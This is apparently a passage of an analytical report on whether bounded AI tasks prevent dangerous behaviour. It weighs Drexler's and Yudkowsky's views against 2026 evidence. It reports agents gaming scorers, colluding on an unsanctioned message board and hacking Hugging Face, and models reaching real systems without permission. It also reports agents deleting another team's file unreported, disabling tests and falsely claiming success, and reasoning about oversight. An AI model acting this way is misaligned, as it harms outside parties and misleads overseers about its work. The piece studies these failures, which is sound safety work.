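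There is no sign that AlphaProof ever did anything except look for proofs, and its interface did not allow it to do anything else. Some of its practice statements were mistranslated, which DeepMind handled by letting the program disprove statements as well as prove them. AlphaProof extends AlphaZero's record to a subject where results have value outside the game, but Yudkowsky had already conceded the case of theorem proving to Ngo.

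AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a harder case for the critics because it has much broader knowledge. It uses Gemini, Google's general language model, to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. It therefore combines a general model's knowledge with a narrow output and a goal that someone has specified as a score.

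AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method, from 1969, needed 49. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, and it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by about 1%. A dangerous planner is supposed to seek, among other things, more computing power and improvements to itself. AlphaEvolve provided some of both because engineers asked for them, and it did so in code that people could read before using it. This is very close to Drexler's picture of AI improving AI through separate tasks.

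However, when Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in late 2025, they found that it would exploit weaknesses in the scoring code. If the code checked a condition only at certain points, for example, the system might find an answer that met the condition at those points but not between them. The mathematicians had to write stricter tests. A false answer to a geometry problem is easy to reject once somebody notices it, and nothing rewarded the system for hiding it. A plan for a bank or an army would be much harder to score and check.

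Phan and colleagues tested general agents on the same kind of work with a wider interface. In one test, they told each agent to prove an open conjecture independently, but a trail of links or files led to someone else's supposed proof. Even the best-behaved of the nine agents opened it in 52% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 did so in 98%. AlphaProof could not have done this, because Lean provides no way to open someone else's work.

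A narrow interface makes this kind of cheating impossible, but AI companies have not relied on narrow interfaces for their most ambitious mathematics. Phan and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the problems AI has now solved. OpenAI solved it with a large team of agents.

### Bounded tests that spilled into real systems

The most serious evidence from 2026 comes from tests of hacking skill. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden "flag". The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

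*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group.

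The agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. They then spent days working on ways to make the scorer accept it, including ways to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found that this was unnecessary, because the scorer did not check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way.

This is a problem for the view that dangerous subgoals are useful only when a goal has indefinite scope and duration. Retrieving a flag is a small task with a clear end, but an agent that maximizes its chance of passing can always gain a little by learning more about the scorer or removing another reason for failure. Bounding the task therefore does not limit how much effort a planner puts into making sure it succeeds. A less demanding goal would set such a limit, but the benchmark didn't give the agents one.

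Drexler's case against collusion relied partly on honest critics and a lack of shared memory. The message board gave these agents a shared memory that nobody had planned. At least one agent called another's activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to an extract quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum discussion of the report. Such a refusal helps people only if they hear about it, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

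The investigation has limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. Phan and colleagues also note that the agents had reduced safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

Anthropic's incidents began with human error. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, found that Claude models had reached the internet and entered three organisations' systems without permission. A fourth case followed in September. Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Here too, the models lacked the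 safeguards of the released versions.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned even though the models believed they were in a simulation, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A plan for breaking into a simulated company also works on a real one, so the models could harm outsiders without having that as a goal. Yudkowsky had warned Ngo of this risk when they discussed a planner that deals only in hypothetical situations.

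Anthropic first searched 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, but missed the fourth case. It then searched 481 million records and found no others, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Four cases in 481 million records is not a useful estimate of risk, because the model probably had no opportunity to reach the internet in most of them. The incidents show that a limit on actions can fail through an ordinary error in setting up a computer network. AlphaZero's limit is much sturdier because its neural network has no output for any action except a move.

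### How often agents cheat

Some AI models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated the most of the 20 models, in 62.8% of runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

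In one scenario Faisal describes, somebody asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it. The job is small and has an obvious end, but the agent does it in a way that harms another team. This is close to the side effects that Drexler wanted developers to penalise.

The low scores support Drexler's position more than AlphaZero does. GPT-6.2 Astra has very broad knowledge and can act on a computer, yet it almost always did these jobs as intended. Its good behaviour cannot come from being limited to a narrow subject, so it must come largely from how OpenAI trained and instructed it. Critics can answer that the jobs are routine, whereas they worry about much harder tasks where a planner has more to gain. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar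 jobs.

There are fewer figures from actual use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found serious evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and serious false claims of success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents reasoned that they should not switch off a test, then quietly switched it off anyway.

Training seems to cause part of the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of released models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. In every pair the later version exploited flaws in its tasks more often, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in coding tests (301%) than in others (43%), perhaps because coding makes up so much of the training. The earlier versions may have exploited fewer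 flaws partly because they sometimes could not get far enough into a task to do so.

This is a problem for Drexler's claim that optimising a system harder for a bounded task makes it safer. Much of this training used mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, which are about as bounded as tasks get. His claim assumes that developers measure the quality of the work correctly and penalise harm. When they reward whatever passes an imperfect check, stronger optimisation can teach a model to pass the check instead of doing the work well.

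OpenAI found a related change in o3 and later reasoning models. As reinforcement learning went on, the models reasoned more about how a task was scored and who might be overseeing it. The researchers call this "metagaming" and saw it in games and in tests of ability and safety. AlphaZero never does this, however long it trains. OpenAI stresses that metagaming does no harm by itself, but a model would need it to evade its monitors. Metagaming is also a modest form of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, and it emerged as a by-product of training for ability, as he had thought possible.

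Teams of agents pose a further risk for Drexler's model of many cooperating services. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Services that build on one another's work could therefore spread cheating as well as useful results.

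### Habits or plans

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security firm Dreadnode, tested how far instructions can reduce cheating, using 22 models, 23 hacking exercises and three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut this to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test.

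Such behaviour may be a set of habits left over from training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward. It argues that most known misbehaviour looks like reflex, because the same actions persist even where they no longer serve any purpose. In one CheatBench run that fits this description well, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them with its next command.

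The Hugging Face attack is harder to describe as a reflex. The agents divided up work, ran experiments, and kept looking for new approaches over several days. Their aim may still have been only to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they wanted resources or survival for their own sake. But they pursued that aim by changing their methods when they met obstacles, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting something.

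Developers can find the situations that trigger a bad habit and train the model out of it, and the newest models' low scores suggest that this sometimes works. But if a model is searching for whatever will get the job accepted, blocking one method may lead it to try another, as when Kouremetis's models searched the web less and probed the test's own systems more.
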